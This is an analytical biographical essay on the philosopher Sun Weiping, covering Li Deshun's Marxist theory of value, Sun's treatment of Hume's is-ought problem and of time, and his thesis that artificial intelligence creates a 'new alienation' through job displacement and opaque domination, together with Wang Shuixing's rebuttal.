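# Sun Weiping: a career in the philosophy of value and the turn to artificial intelligence

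## Sun Weiping's career and the Chinese philosophy of value

Sun Weiping (孙伟平) is a Chinese philosopher who worked first on the theory of value and later on artificial intelligence. He was a deputy director of the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, and then became a professor at Shanghai University. Chongqing University's lecture notice *The 49th Red Rock Lecture Series* (2024) lists his main fields as axiology and the "philosophy of intelligence". Axiology, or the philosophy of value, is the study of what value is, where it comes from and how people can justify their judgments about it.

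The philosophy of value and the study of artificial intelligence are closely connected in Sun's work. He was trained in a school of Marxist value theory that traces value to practice, meaning purposeful human activity that changes both the world and the people who act. If value comes from practice, then a machine that takes over human work is a problem for the theory of value as well as for economics, because it removes people from the activity on which value depends. Sun (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* that intelligent systems are displacing human work and coming to dominate the people who live among them. "Alienation" is Marx's term for the condition in which what people make becomes a foreign power over them.

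### From the standard of truth to core socialist values

Chinese philosophy of value is a young field. Wu (2018), in *Chinese Philosophy of Value over the Past Four Decades*, traces it to reflection on the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval that Mao Zedong launched in 1966, and to the needs of the economic reforms that followed. The direct trigger, in Wu's account, was the debate on the standard of truth. In that debate, which ran through 1978, the view that practice is the only test of truth prevailed over the view that Mao's pronouncements could stand on their own authority.

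Wu's summary does not explain the step from truth to value, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Anyone who tests a policy by its results has to decide which results count as good, and for whom, and a theory of truth cannot settle that. People in China had plenty of reasons to ask these questions, since the country had just been through the Cultural Revolution and was about to reorganise its economy.

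In *Afterword*, a commentary on a group of papers about contemporary Chinese Marxism, Wang, Peters and colleagues write that this work began in the early 1980s with the essence of value. The philosophers who took it up had little to build on. Li Deshun, who later supervised Sun's doctorate, gives a first-hand account of the earlier situation in *Value Theory* (Li, 2014), the English edition of a book first published in China in the 1980s. He writes that Chinese scholars had long treated beauty as a topic in the theory of knowledge and had approached morality from the standpoint of class struggle. Many also took materialism to mean that whatever is objective must lie in the object. To them, the observation that value differs from person to person sounded like idealism, which was a serious charge against a Marxist.

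The habit faded slowly. In a preface dated March 1987, Li recalls that the most popular topic had until recently been the "truth of value", and that people disputed whether such truth had a class nature and whether several truths of value could exist at once. Li thought these were really questions about truth, and a sign that theorists of value had not yet identified their own subject matter. Li had also come to the field through the theory of knowledge, and only later decided that axiology was a third basic branch of philosophy alongside it and ontology.

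Attention then moved from value, which in this literature is what a thing means for someone, to evaluation, the act of judging what it means. Such judgments can be mistaken. In Wu's account, the next shift was to "values", meaning the convictions people hold, and especially to core socialist values, the official set of twelve (including prosperity, democracy, justice and patriotism) that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. Individual careers followed much the same path. Feng Ping, a value philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, entered the field in 1985 and has worked on evaluation theory, modern Western value philosophy and now contemporary Chinese core values, according to Beijing Normal University's *Guest Professors and Associated Staff*.

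This last shift changed the philosopher's job from asking what value is, with no conclusion fixed in advance, to expounding an official list of values. Wu nonetheless counts the clarification of core socialist values among the field's main achievements. The other achievement Wu lists is more philosophical. It is an account of value that starts from the subject and rests on the theory of practice. Sun was trained on Li's book, which gives a detailed version of that account.

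### Li Deshun on value and the subject

Li wrote the book as a doctoral thesis, finished in 1986 under the title *Value, Truth and Freedom*. Its central claim is that value is the significance of an object for a subject, meaning the person, group or society for whom the object has value. Li observes that water and fire follow their natures and are neither harmful nor useful in themselves, though people say that floods and fires have no mercy. Whether a fire is good depends on the condition of the people near it and their relation to it, so the same fire can warm one person and destroy another's house.

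Li argues at length that value is not a matter of opinion. The book separates "subjectivity" from "subjectiveness". Subjectiveness covers what goes on in a person's mind, such as wishes, tastes and beliefs. Subjectivity covers the whole situation of a person as a living and social being who acts on things, and most of that situation is objective. For example, a fire burns a person even if he believes it is harmless. Value therefore varies with the subject but not with the subject's opinions, which allows Li to say both that value is relative to someone and that a science of value is possible.

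This rests on Li's reading of "subject" and "object" as roles within practice, in which somebody acts and something is acted upon. Li does not use the terms for two kinds of thing, humans and nature; Li (2013), in *Values of Our Times*, blames that picture on Descartes and on the older habit of dividing the world into fixed substances. The relation between subject and object has two sides. The person has to grasp the thing as it is, which concerns truth, and the thing matters to the person in some way, which is value.

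Li distinguishes questions of fact from questions of value in his reply to a joke Bertrand Russell made about the American pragmatist John Dewey. Russell imagined someone asking, "Did you have coffee this morning?" An ordinary person would try to remember, but a follower of Dewey would have to carry out two experiments before answering, because pragmatists judge a belief by its consequences. Li replies that Russell picked the wrong kind of question. Whether someone drank coffee is a question of fact, with one correct answer for everybody. To test a theory of value, Russell should have asked whether the coffee was delicious, which depends on who was drinking it.

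Li's 2013 essay therefore ends with the slogan that truth is monistic and value is pluralistic. Truth is one because humankind as a whole is the only knowing subject, and what it reliably finds out does not change from person to person. Values are many because a single set of values would require a single subject, and in real life there are many. Li contrasts this view with the two Western schools that shaped the early Chinese debates. Positivists such as Russell put value outside the reach of science, while some pragmatists declared truth to be a form of value. Li wants to keep truth and value distinct and to explain both in terms of practice.

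Li also finds a precedent in Chinese thought, in Daoism rather than Confucianism. Confucian thinkers made human nature the measure of all value and then concluded that human nature must itself be valuable; Xunzi, for instance, called man the noblest being on earth. Li compares this to arguing that a ruler must have length because people measure length with it. The argument shifts between two meanings of "value" and presents a judgment of worth as a fact. Li blames this reasoning for centuries of dogmatism about values. Zhuangzi, by contrast, noticed that "noble" and "mean" depend on where the observer stands, and that things are neither from the standpoint of the Dao, the order of nature as a whole. But Li thinks the Daoists lacked a theory of the observer, and so had little practical advice beyond letting things take their course.

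The account is attractive because it allows for disagreement about values while leaving room for argument. If value depends on the real situation of the subject, then people can be wrong about what is good for them, and others can show them why. Li also draws a political lesson, arguing that many of history's tragedies happened because some people imposed a single scheme of values for their own benefit and stripped others of their rights. Li began writing ten years after the Cultural Revolution and presumably had it in mind.

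The weak spots are in Li's notion of the subject. Li treats individuals, groups, whole societies and even humankind as subjects, each with its own values, and expects agreement to come from the "overlap" between them. That works where the overlap is large. Where a society and one of its members want incompatible things, the theory describes the conflict accurately but provides little basis for deciding who should give way, beyond the principle that subjects deserve equal treatment. The core socialist values are an example. Li can say that a nation is a subject and so may have values as a nation, but it does not follow that every citizen shares them or ought to. The argument about truth has a similar problem. It depends on treating humankind as the sole subject of knowledge, but in the discussion of value humankind is one specific subject among others. Li needs to explain why practice unites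 people when they seek knowledge and divides them when they value things, and the statement that truth does not change with people is closer to the conclusion than to an argument for it.

Li holds that only humans can be subjects. Some environmental philosophers want to treat nature or wildlife as a subject on equal terms with people, and Li asks how a forest would carry out its obligations. Someone would have to speak for it, much as priests speak for a god, and Li suspects that the spokesmen would use the position to win privileges or escape their own duties. This is a shrewd political warning but a less convincing argument about value, because it requires a being to be capable of having rights and obligations before anything can matter to it. Water is good for a horse in the ordinary sense, though horses have no obligations. Li could answer that "value" in the philosophical sense belongs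 to practice, and that only people engage in practice, but that would settle the matter by definition.

### Sun's training, posts and offices

Sun made his career in the institutions of this school. Its earliest firmly dated record is his book *Shi shi yu jia zhi* ("Fact and Value", 2000), on David Hume's problem of how statements about what is the case could support conclusions about what ought to be done. The book was published in Beijing in a series of doctoral theses, with Li as the supervisor. The topic is close to Li's own concerns, since his *Value Theory* has a section on whether "what should be" can be derived from "what is". A University of Zurich database that lists the book gives Sun's year of birth as 1966. Sun holds a doctorate in philosophy, but it is unclear where and when he received it.

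By 2013 Sun was at the CASS Institute of Philosophy, the affiliation given on his essay "Value and Time". Li placed the essay directly after the introduction in *Values of Our Times*, a collection meant to present Chinese value theory to English-language readers. The dates of Sun's senior posts in Beijing are unconfirmed, but by April 2024 Chongqing University described him as a former deputy director of the institute and former editor-in-chief of the journal *World Philosophy*. Li, Sun's teacher, was also a deputy director of the institute, though his affiliation in 2013 was with the China University of Political Science and Law.

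Sun moved from Beijing to Shanghai between 2013 and mid-2022. He was in Shanghai University's philosophy department when the essay on alienation appeared in June 2022. No more precise date for the move is available, so it is unclear whether he turned to AI before or after it. He kept his ties with the academy. In 2024 he was both a Distinguished Weichang Scholar Professor at Shanghai University and a professor and doctoral supervisor at the School of Marxism of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

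According to Chongqing University, as of 2024 Sun chaired the Value Philosophy Professional Committee and was a vice president of the Chinese Association for Dialectical Materialism. He was also a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. By then he had been publishing on AI for at least two years, so he was working on the new subject while holding a leading position in the philosophy of value.

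Chongqing University credits Sun with 15 monographs, 25 co-authored books, 12 edited volumes, 2 translations and more than 300 papers and articles. The last figure includes translations and newspaper pieces, so it is a better measure of Sun's reach than of Sun's research. The university also lists two major projects funded by the National Social Science Foundation. Sun writes for officials and the general public as well as for other philosophers, in publications that range from *Philosophical Research*, an academic journal, to *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, and the *People's Daily*.

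Shanghai University's philosophy department belongs to the School of Marxism, whose newsletter covers its professors' publications. The issue for the first half of April 2025, Shanghai University's *半月志* (2025), leads with an article by Sun in *Social Sciences in China*. Its title translates as "The basic contradiction of society and the driving force of social development in the intelligent age". "Basic contradiction" is a standard term in Chinese Marxism for the tension between a society's productive forces and the relations under which people produce, and between its economic base and its political and cultural institutions. By 2025, then, Sun was using long-established concepts from historical materialism to write about a society that depends on AI.

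## Two studies of value: Hume's problem and the role of time

Li's theory of value implies that someone who studies a person's situation closely should be able to work out what that person ought to do. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, doubted that facts alone could support such a conclusion. Sun wrote his doctoral thesis on this doubt, and it comes up again in his later essay on time.

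### The missing premise

Hume raised the problem in one paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which Aimatsu quotes at the start of *Hume's Moral Philosophy and Norms*. Hume observed that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to sentences that all contain "ought". He asked them to explain how "ought" statements could follow from "is" statements, which are so different. He expected this small demand to overturn all the popular systems of morality.

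A medical example shows the difficulty:

1. This drug lowers fever.
2. You have a fever.
3. Therefore you ought to take this drug.

The conclusion does not follow, though most people would readily accept it. Both premises could be true while a doctor had good reason to leave the fever alone for a day to see how it develops before making a diagnosis. To be valid, the argument needs another premise, such as "you ought to do whatever lowers your fever", which already contains an "ought". Adding more facts does not help. Even if the fever is dangerous and the patient wants to live, an "ought" follows only if people ought to avoid danger or to do what serves their wishes.

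Philosophers disagree about what Hume wanted to prove. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare read the passage as stating a basic rule for moral reasoning, "Hume's law". Liu Jun (2011), in *A Discussion of "Hume's Law"*, reports that many later ethicists think Hume only wanted people to notice a leap in their thinking. If Hume was stating a rule of logic, Sun can answer him only with a valid argument, but if he was pointing out a leap, Sun needs to explain how people make it and when they make it well.

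Hume thought that values come from people's passions, meaning their desires, and not from the world, according to Pomona College's *The Fact-Value Distinction* (2022), a set of notes for an ethics course. The English philosopher G. E. Moore agreed that nobody perceives values with the senses but held that there are still facts about them, of a "non-natural" kind. Neither view suits a Marxist of Li's school, who wants values to be objective and also to belong to ordinary human life.

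### Sun's answer from practice

In Chinese, "Hume's problem" can mean either Hume's doubts about causation and induction or the gap between fact and value, as Li Bo, Yu and Yang (2018) explain in *The Structure and Deconstruction of Hume Problem in Double Dimensions*. The title of Sun's book, *Fact and Value: Hume's Problem and Attempts to Solve It*, makes clear that he meant the gap between fact and value. The Chinese subtitle does not distinguish singular from plural, so it could refer to earlier philosophers' attempts or to a single attempt of Sun's own.

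The solution Sun defended in the book is unconfirmed. *The Value Predicament of "Hume's Problem" and Its Contemporary Answer* (Yang, Chen and Jiang, 2009) quotes two of his articles that outline his view. In 1997, three years before the book, Sun wrote that axiology and ethics could not avoid the question of how to derive value judgments and establish a science of value. In 2007 he described three ways in which people derive such judgments from facts in practice: by intuition, by trial and error, and by "conscious and scientific" reasoning. He ranked them by how free and self-aware the person is.

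The fever illustrates all three. A man who reaches for the pills that worked last winter relies on intuition. If he has none left, he may try a different remedy and see whether he feels better. A doctor who knows the results of clinical trials, examines the patient and asks what he wants from treatment reasons consciously and scientifically.

Yang, Chen and Jiang explain why practice should be able to do this. People act for a purpose, and to succeed they have to know both how things are and what they need. Finding out facts and judging values are therefore parts of the same activity. The resulting judgments become habits, customs and norms, which guide what people do next. The three complain that philosophers who deny that facts can lead to values demand a neutral reasoner, whose own aims, interests and needs play no part in the inference. Such a reasoner cannot work out what to do from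 facts about the drug alone.

This is a fair description of how people think. The inference feels natural because a patient with a fever already wants to recover and thinks recovery is worthwhile. But it works because this desire and judgment supply the missing premise. Hume could accept all of this, since he held that people's desires are the source of their values.

Sun's school talks about needs where Hume talks about desires, so a doctor can correct a patient who thinks the drug is useless. But this does not derive an "ought" from an "is", because "need" has two meanings. If "he needs the drug" means that he will not recover without it, it states a fact, and an "ought" follows only if he ought to recover. If it means that he should have the drug, it is already a value judgment. An addict needs his next dose in the factual sense, but few people would conclude that he ought to take it.

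A defender of the theory might reply that only reasonable needs count, but calling a need reasonable is itself a value judgment. In the introduction to *Values of Our Times*, Li criticises colleagues who define value as the satisfaction of "reasonable" demands without examining that judgment. Yang, Chen and Jiang come close to the same difficulty. They concede that success does not prove an action rational and that people must also look at its long-term effects on society as a whole, but someone then has to decide which of those effects are good.

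Yang, Chen and Jiang also cite Sun for a more radical claim, that external things become facts only once they enter the range of human activity. An unknown plant whose bark lowers fever would be a thing but not yet a fact. This makes facts resemble values, since both now require a subject, but it has a serious drawback. The three go on to say that different subjects have different facts, whereas Li insisted that a question of fact has one correct answer for everybody. The claim also doesn't help with the fever example, because the drug's effect is still something that is the case, even if it depends on human activity to count as a fact.

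The American philosopher John Searle also tried to derive an "ought" from human activity, but in a different way. Ren (2024) explains in *Hume's Problem in Natural Law and Legal Positivism* that Searle separated brute facts from institutional ones. It is a brute fact that a man uttered certain words, but an institutional fact that he made a promise, because promises exist only where people have a practice of promising. Since promising means taking on an obligation, it seems to follow that he ought to keep his word. This argument comes closer to meeting Hume's demand than Sun's three ways of reasoning do, but its "ought" binds only people who accept the institution. An anthropologist, for example, can report that a duel is obligatory under a local code of honour without believing that anyone ought to fight it.

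Marxists could also admit to the value premise. In *The Unity of "Fact" and "Value"*, Liu Yong'an (2014) argues that Marxism has always had a clear moral position, with an ethical motive for its scientific work and the final aim of realising moral values. On this reading, Marxists begin with both values and facts, rather than deriving their values from facts, and use the facts to work out which of their ideals people can achieve. This position is more modest than a science of value and easier to defend.

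Many Chinese philosophers still hope to solve Hume's problem. Sun Hongpu and Wei (2024), in *"Be" and "Should" from the Perspective of Marxism*, argue that the gap between fact and value is a problem about practice, which scholars have mistaken for a problem about knowledge. Western pragmatists have made similar attempts, and Määttänen (2023) argues in *Facts and Values After David Hume* that Hume was wrong to equate experience with sense perception. But Shuang (2015), who reviews the work of Hilary Putnam and others in *Can the Gap of "Fact-Value" Be Crossed*, concludes that the turn to pragmatism went from one extreme to the other without settling the question. Sun Weiping's appeal to practice explains why people cross the gap so easily, but it gives them no argument that would persuade someone who rejects their purposes.

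### Value within a lifetime

In his 2013 essay "Value and Time", Sun asks what follows if values belong to human practice. He starts from the claim that no value is "super-historical". Values arise in the course of history, which runs in only one direction.

Sun argues that time matters to value only because of what people do with it, and that the time before human beings existed has no bearing on the subject. He quotes Marx's remark that time is the measure of human life and also "the space for its development". He then adapts an idea from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who made time the horizon for any understanding of being, and proposes that time must also be the horizon for understanding value. Sun regards the belief that God gave things their value before people existed as a matter of faith.

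Sun's best argument starts from the fact that each person has one life of limited length. Time, he writes, is a resource that nobody can store, reuse, lend or exchange, and people create everything of value within it. How they spend it is therefore one of the basic questions of life. He thinks people who ignore this tend towards fatalism because they overlook their own power to change things in the time they have.

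According to this argument, time is valuable whatever a person's aims are. A musician and a farmer want different things, but both need time to pursue them. The argument also explains why Sun treats control over other people's time as a form of power. He borrows several rules from *A Geography of Time* by the social psychologist Robert Levine, including that status determines who waits, and that the longer people will wait for someone, the higher that person's status.

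### Stolen labour time and free time

Sun applies the same idea to exploitation. Following Marx, he holds that slave-owners, landowners and capitalists really take other people's time, though they appear to take their labour and its products. Suppose a factory worker produces the equivalent of his daily wage in six hours and works for ten. Marx called the work done in the other four hours surplus labour, and the employer keeps what it produces. The worker cannot simply refuse, because he has to sell his time cheaply to live, and has to sell it again the next day. Sun adds that companies move their factories to developing countries because an hour of work costs less there.

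This seems to contradict his statement that nobody can exchange time, but what the worker sells is probably control over what he does during those hours. The hours are still part of the worker's life, and he cannot buy them back with his wages, so the loss is more serious than the loss of an object of the same price.

Sun also uses "value" here in a different, economic sense taken from Marx, in which the value of a commodity is the labour time that goes into producing it. This differs from value in Li's sense, since a coat may take ten hours to sew and be of no use to someone in the tropics. In *Four Theses on Value*, Yu Wujin (2010) argues that any fruitful discussion of value must first separate it from use-value. Lu Pinyue (2017) goes further in *Marx's "Definition of Value" Revisited*, arguing that the mainstream school took its definition of value as the satisfaction of human needs from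 a sentence in which Marx was stating a view he opposed. Lu holds that the usefulness of things is a matter for science and technology, and that philosophers should study value as a relation between people, beginning with labour value in *Capital*.

If Lu is right, Sun has combined two theories that do not belong together. The argument about exploitation can still hold, because it does not depend on the labour theory of value. It requires only that the worker has a limited life and that someone else controls a large part of it for his own benefit. That is bad for the worker in Li's sense, regardless of what determines the prices of goods.

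"Theft" is harder to justify because it implies that the time rightfully belongs to the worker, which a slave-owner would have denied. Sun's theory can explain why slavery was bad for slaves and good for their owners. To say that the owners ought to have freed them, he needs a further premise, for example that everyone has an equal claim to his own life. That is a very good premise, but it does not follow from the history of exploitation. This is Hume's problem again, and Sun does not mention it.

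Sun then discusses how people might recover the time. He quotes Marx's prediction that once working people appropriate their own surplus labour, society will reduce necessary work to what people need, and production will grow so fast that everyone has more disposable time. People could use that time to develop their abilities freely and in many directions. Inventions also save time. Trains and cars shorten journeys, the telegraph and the internet shorten the wait for a message, and automatic machines shorten production.

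Marx argued that the gain in free time depends on who controls the surplus. When Sun discusses machines, he drops this condition and writes that free time is increasing as labour becomes more efficient. But if a machine halves the time needed to make a chair, the workshop's owner can send the carpenters home at noon, have them make twice as many chairs, or dismiss half of them. Competition pushes him towards the last two. On Sun's own account of capitalism, we should not expect efficiency alone to give workers more free time.

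### The telephone

Sun considers one objection to this optimism, that some inventions meant to save time end up wasting it. The telephone made long-distance communication quick and easy, but as it spread and calls became cheap, people began to spend hours on unnecessary calls. He admits that newspapers, films, television and the internet have had the same effect, and he complains in particular about the time people lose to soap operas.

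Sun replies that it is illogical to blame new technology for the waste, because people control the technology and decide whether and how to use it. This fits the theory he learned from Li, under which the same telephone is good for a woman who calls a doctor and bad for a student who talks through the night before an exam.

But the reply does not fully support Sun's conclusion. A telephone can be good or bad depending on its use, but it does not follow that each user freely chooses that use. Sun observes that people make more unnecessary calls when calls are cheap, so the design and price of a technology affect what people do with it. Other people's choices also matter, since an employee who refuses to own a telephone may lose the job once most employers expect to reach their staff by telephone. Sun had just explained that workers do not control their working time, so they probably do not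 fully control the devices they use during it either.

In this school, "the subject" can mean an individual or a whole society, and Sun moves from "people" in general to "the subject" without saying which he means. The reply is convincing only if he means a society. A society may well be able to decide how it uses the telephone, through laws on working hours, for instance, but it does not follow that any one of its members can. His later work on AI is much more pessimistic about what users can control.

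Describing the calls as unnecessary is also a value judgment. A long conversation with an old friend conveys little information and is a waste by the standard of efficiency, but it may be one of the best uses of an evening for human development, which is Sun's reason for wanting free time. He needs some account of what makes free time well spent, and the essay contains little beyond warnings against idleness and consumerism.

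### How values change and whether any last

The rest of the essay is about how people inherit and revise values. Sun's main example is tools. A tool contains the work and ideas of earlier generations, serves a present need and helps to make something that does not exist yet. People also inherit harm, such as polluted air and water. Buddhists explain present suffering by deeds in an earlier life. Sun keeps the chain of cause and effect but traces it to what people have actually done, so people can change it.

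He concludes from this that the living must never use up the resources of later generations. The reasoning illustrates his practical route from facts to values, in which people suffer from past damage, learn what caused it and resolve to act differently. It also needs the premise that the lives of future people matter. This premise is awkward for a theory in which things have value for subjects who act, since future people cannot yet act. Sun can answer that the subject is humankind as a whole, which includes future people.

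A thing's value can also change while the thing itself stays the same. Sun mentions the bow, once a formidable weapon and now a piece of sports equipment, and the abacus, which calculators and computers have made almost useless. Some rare ores, by contrast, were ignored until industry needed them and had the technology to smelt them. Sun attributes such changes to shifts in the subject's purposes, needs and abilities. The bow suggests a small correction to this explanation. Soldiers still need to hit a distant enemy, but guns do it better, so the value of a thing depends on the alternatives as well as on the person who uses it.

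Sun nonetheless thinks that some values are eternal. He starts from Shusun Bao, a nobleman of the Spring and Autumn period, who named virtue, achievements and words as three ways to become immortal. For Sun, whatever helps humankind survive and develop has value for as long as human beings exist, and his chief example is protecting the environment. He still ties value to a subject, so "eternal" here means lasting as long as the subject does, which is consistent with his denial that values exist outside history.

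Sun rejects any "truth of value" that holds for everyone at all times and places. People who preach such truths, he writes, are expressing their own beliefs and interests or spreading propaganda, and history will expose them. This is the weakest part of the essay. Sun calls time an impartial judge, but he also warns against measuring the past by the present, because the ancients cannot answer back. Later generations have interests of their own, and by his theory their verdict is one more judgment by a particular subject. They may know more about the consequences of what people did, but that is a reason to listen to them on matters of fact, and it does not make them impartial about values.

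### Other books on value

Sun and Chen Xinhan also edited *Research on Axiology* (价值论研究, 2019), a 193-page volume listed in Hunan Normal University's library catalogue. Its six sections include basic theory, evaluation and core socialist values. A research centre at Shanghai University compiled it with the national committee on the philosophy of value, which suggests that Sun had ties to the university by 2019. *After Ethics* (伦理学之后), *The Methodology of Value Philosophy* (价值哲学方法论) and *The Axiological Turn* (价值论转向) may also be his, but these titles, their dates and their arguments remain unconfirmed.

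## The argument that artificial intelligence creates a new alienation

In 2013 Sun still trusted people to control their technology. By the end of 2020 he was arguing that AI had become a power over the people who made it. He called this condition "new alienation", after Marx's account of work under capitalism.

### Alienation in Marx

Xiao Feng, who also teaches at Shanghai University, lists Marx's four forms of alienation in *The Capitalisation of Digital Technology and the New Alienation of Labour* (2022). A weaver in a nineteenth-century cotton mill illustrates all four. She is alienated from the cloth she makes, because it belongs to the mill's owner and selling it makes him richer and more powerful. She is alienated from the work itself, because she controls neither her hours, which the owner sets, nor her pace, which the loom sets. Marx also held that free, purposeful activity is what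 makes people human, and she has to spend hers on staying alive, so her work alienates her from her own nature. Finally, she is alienated from other people, above all the owner, who lives on what she produces.

Alienation in this sense is a condition rather than a feeling, so a weaver who controls neither the cloth nor the loom is alienated even if she is cheerful. The idea fits well with the theory Sun learned from Li, who separated a person's objective situation from what the person thinks of it.

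Marx thought machinery made alienation easier to see. Xiao quotes his remark in *Capital* that workers do not use the conditions of labour, but the conditions of labour use them. A weaver at a handloom can slow down when her back aches, but at a power loom she has to keep up with the machine. Marx blamed the capitalist use of looms rather than the looms themselves, and Sun's critics make the same distinction about AI.

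### From useful machines to an alien force

Sun's earliest known publication on AI is "Reflections on the Value of Artificial Intelligence" (关于人工智能的价值反思), published in *Philosophical Research*, issue 10, 2017. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan (2021) quotes, as an example of optimism, Sun's statement that AI can take over repetitive, monotonous and heavy work and free people from toxic or dangerous workplaces. One remark about benefits does not make Sun an optimist, but the benefits are real, since a miner who no longer breathes dust is better off, provided he can earn a living some other way.

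Sun published "Artificial Intelligence and the 'New Alienation' of Human Beings" (人工智能与人的"新异化") in the last 2020 issue of the Chinese journal *Social Sciences in China*. The 2022 English essay has the same title and is probably a translation, though it is unclear how much he revised it. He may also have begun developing the argument in a book on society and history in the information age (信息时代的社会历史观), but the book's date and contents are unconfirmed.

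In the abstract of the 2022 essay, Sun describes AI as revolutionary, overwhelming and still immature. As AI changes people and society, he writes, it "splits into its own opposites" and becomes a new alien force. This dialectical language does not explain how the reversal happens. A plausible example is a hospital whose managers buy a program to schedule nurses' shifts. Ten years later, nobody on the staff can do the job by hand, the payroll depends on the program, and nurses arrange their children's care around the schedules it produces. The managers cannot easily switch it off, even though nobody wanted it to run the hospital.

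In an intelligent society, production, administration and daily life all rest on AI as their basic technical support. Sun thinks everyone in such a society is becoming a "vassal" or "slave" of a high-speed system, which can dominate people overtly or covertly. A courier fined by an app for arriving late knows what is controlling her, but a job applicant rejected by a program before any person reads her application may never learn that the program exists. Covert domination is a particular problem for a philosophy of practice, which holds that people learn what is good for them by acting and seeing what happens, because people who do not know why they failed cannot learn much from the failure.

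But dependence alone is not slavery. City dwellers depend on sewers and electricity, and few of them feel enslaved. A slave also has a master with his own aims, and Sun's abstract does not mention one. The argument works better if domination means that a system makes decisions about people's lives that they cannot understand, challenge or escape. This definition fits the job applicant's position but not ordinary dependence on sewers and electricity. It also makes domination a matter of degree, so a society could reduce it by giving applicants a right to an explanation and an appeal.

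### People without work

Sun departs furthest from Marx when he discusses work. The mill-owner exploited the weaver, but he needed her, so she had some power and could strike. Sun's "digital poor" have lost even that power because intelligent systems keep replacing human work. They gradually lose the opportunities and values that labour offers. The global economy then excludes them, and their existence becomes "empty and absurd".

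This is not obviously alienation. Two of Marx's forms of alienation concern the worker's product and activity, and someone without work has neither. A taxi driver who loses his job to a driverless car did not build the car. Sun can reply that humankind built it, and that humankind's product has turned against its maker. But this reply moves from the driver to humankind as a whole, which has not lost its job. The same move from individuals to larger subjects caused trouble in Li's theory and in Sun's remarks on the telephone.

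The claim about emptiness is also not fully justified, because practice includes more than paid work. If value comes from practice, people who do nothing purposeful do lose something essential. But the driver may coach a football team or look after his grandchildren, and many pensioners lead full lives without a job. He certainly loses his wage, and perhaps his standing among people who respect a wage. Both losses depend on how a society distributes money and respect as well as on what machines can do.

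### Machines that resemble people

Sun also worries about how AI affects people's idea of themselves. He argues that intelligent robots have blurred the boundary between humans and machines and shaken humans' position as conscious agents, so "What is man?" has become an urgent question. His school holds that only a being that engages in practice can be a subject, so a machine that seemed to engage in practice would threaten the school's whole framework.

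Yuan defends the boundary by arguing that AI cannot engage in practice. Marx wrote that even the worst architect is superior to the best bee, because he builds the structure in his head before he builds it in wax. Yuan argues that AI has no such purposes, and no creativity or self-awareness either. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not know that it was playing Go. Yuan supports this with John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and receive perfect answers, though the man understands neither the questions nor the answers.

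Part of this defence is now less convincing. Yuan holds that AI cannot invent anything or find a new way of doing something, because it cannot go beyond its algorithm. But by late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Yuan's better point is that AI has no needs, not even for food and drink. If so, nothing can matter to it, and it is not a subject in Li's sense. But this does not answer Sun, because a system can dominate people without having purposes of its own, as the power loom did.

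### Sun's remedy

Sun calls for new theories of alienation, for action to build an "ideal society", and for the evolution of human beings, who should develop together with intelligent machines in one "ecological system". He does not propose to stop AI. His goal, like Marx's, is the free and all-round development of people.

Joint evolution is the most distinctive part of the remedy, but it is ambiguous. The nurses who learn to live around the scheduling program have in a sense evolved together with it, but their adaptation was the problem the remedy is meant to solve. Sun needs a way to distinguish development from submission. One test would be whether the nurses can change the program when it does not suit them.

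Sun has no known work on value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and behavior match human values. His argument would apply even to systems that do exactly what their owners want, since they can still put people out of work.

### Telephones and intelligent systems

In his essay on AI, Sun abandons most of what he said about the telephone in 2013. A courier can decline to chat on the phone, but she cannot refuse the delivery app and keep her job, and she cannot refuse a hidden ranking at all. Sun also expected in 2013 that faster machines would save labour and give people free time, but in the later essay he says they leave the digital poor with plenty of time and no place in the economy.

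The two views are compatible if "the subject" in 2013 meant society. On that reading, Sun still thinks that society can control technology, since otherwise he would have no reason to call for constructive action, but he no longer thinks that individual users control it.

The technology justifies part of this change because artificial intelligence, unlike a telephone, can be used to decide who gets a job. But the earlier view was too simple even for telephones. Sun's own reasons for the change are unconfirmed.

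### Wang Shuixing's objection

The Marxist scholar Wang Shuixing (2022) of Jiangxi Normal University answered Sun in *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence*. Wang's abstract denies that AI is a "new alienation", and a footnote names the Chinese version of Sun's essay as the source of that theory. Wang groups the theory with four other "doomsday" views of AI, which predict the singularity, the end of humankind, a useless class and absolute unemployment.

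Marx located the human essence in labour and social relations, and Wang argues that AI enriches both. It takes over dull, mechanical work and leaves people the work that needs intuition, feeling and imagination. A smartphone widens its owner's relations with other people and with the world. Wang concludes that AI confirms the human essence, since people created it and its power is evidence of human power.

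Wang and Sun disagree less than they seem to. Wang accepts that AI causes "new alienation" but calls it an episode in the advance of history, and concludes that AI both alienates people and develops them. Wang thinks it develops them more than it alienates them, but offers no way to compare the two effects. Wang also complains that scholars who blindly follow Western academic discourse lack confidence, which is a poor objection to Sun, whose main concept comes from Marx.

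Wang and Sun also seem to have different subjects in mind, humankind for Wang and the individual for Sun. A program that translates novels may confirm the powers of humankind, but a translator who has lost her living to it experiences those powers as alien. Marx allowed for both. Wang quotes his remark that natural science, through industry, has transformed human life and prepared human emancipation, but omits the end of the sentence, where Marx adds that the immediate effect had to be further dehumanisation.

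Wang calls several of the feared risks "counterfactual", citing the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. These include absolute unemployment, an idea Wang attributes to Han Dongping, but not new alienation. Wang still predicts that AI will replace the great majority of ordinary jobs, and that the people who held them will join a growing class of knowledge workers.

Wang's case is weakest here. Wang does not show that there will be enough creative work, that displaced people will be able to do it, or that AI will not do it instead. Wang's main assurance is that people who can invent a technology can also create institutions to govern it. They often do, but sometimes long after the harm has begun. Cars, for example, were common for decades before most countries required seat belts.

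An earlier essay suggests another reason for Wang's confidence. In *A Reflection on Artificial Intelligence from Marx's Labour Theory of Value*, Wang (2021) argues that only human labour creates economic value. Wang warns that accepting that AI could replace labour completely would mean rejecting this theory and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. Wang may be right about what the theory implies, but this does not show that people will keep their work, since a conflict with the theory would not stop machines from replacing them.

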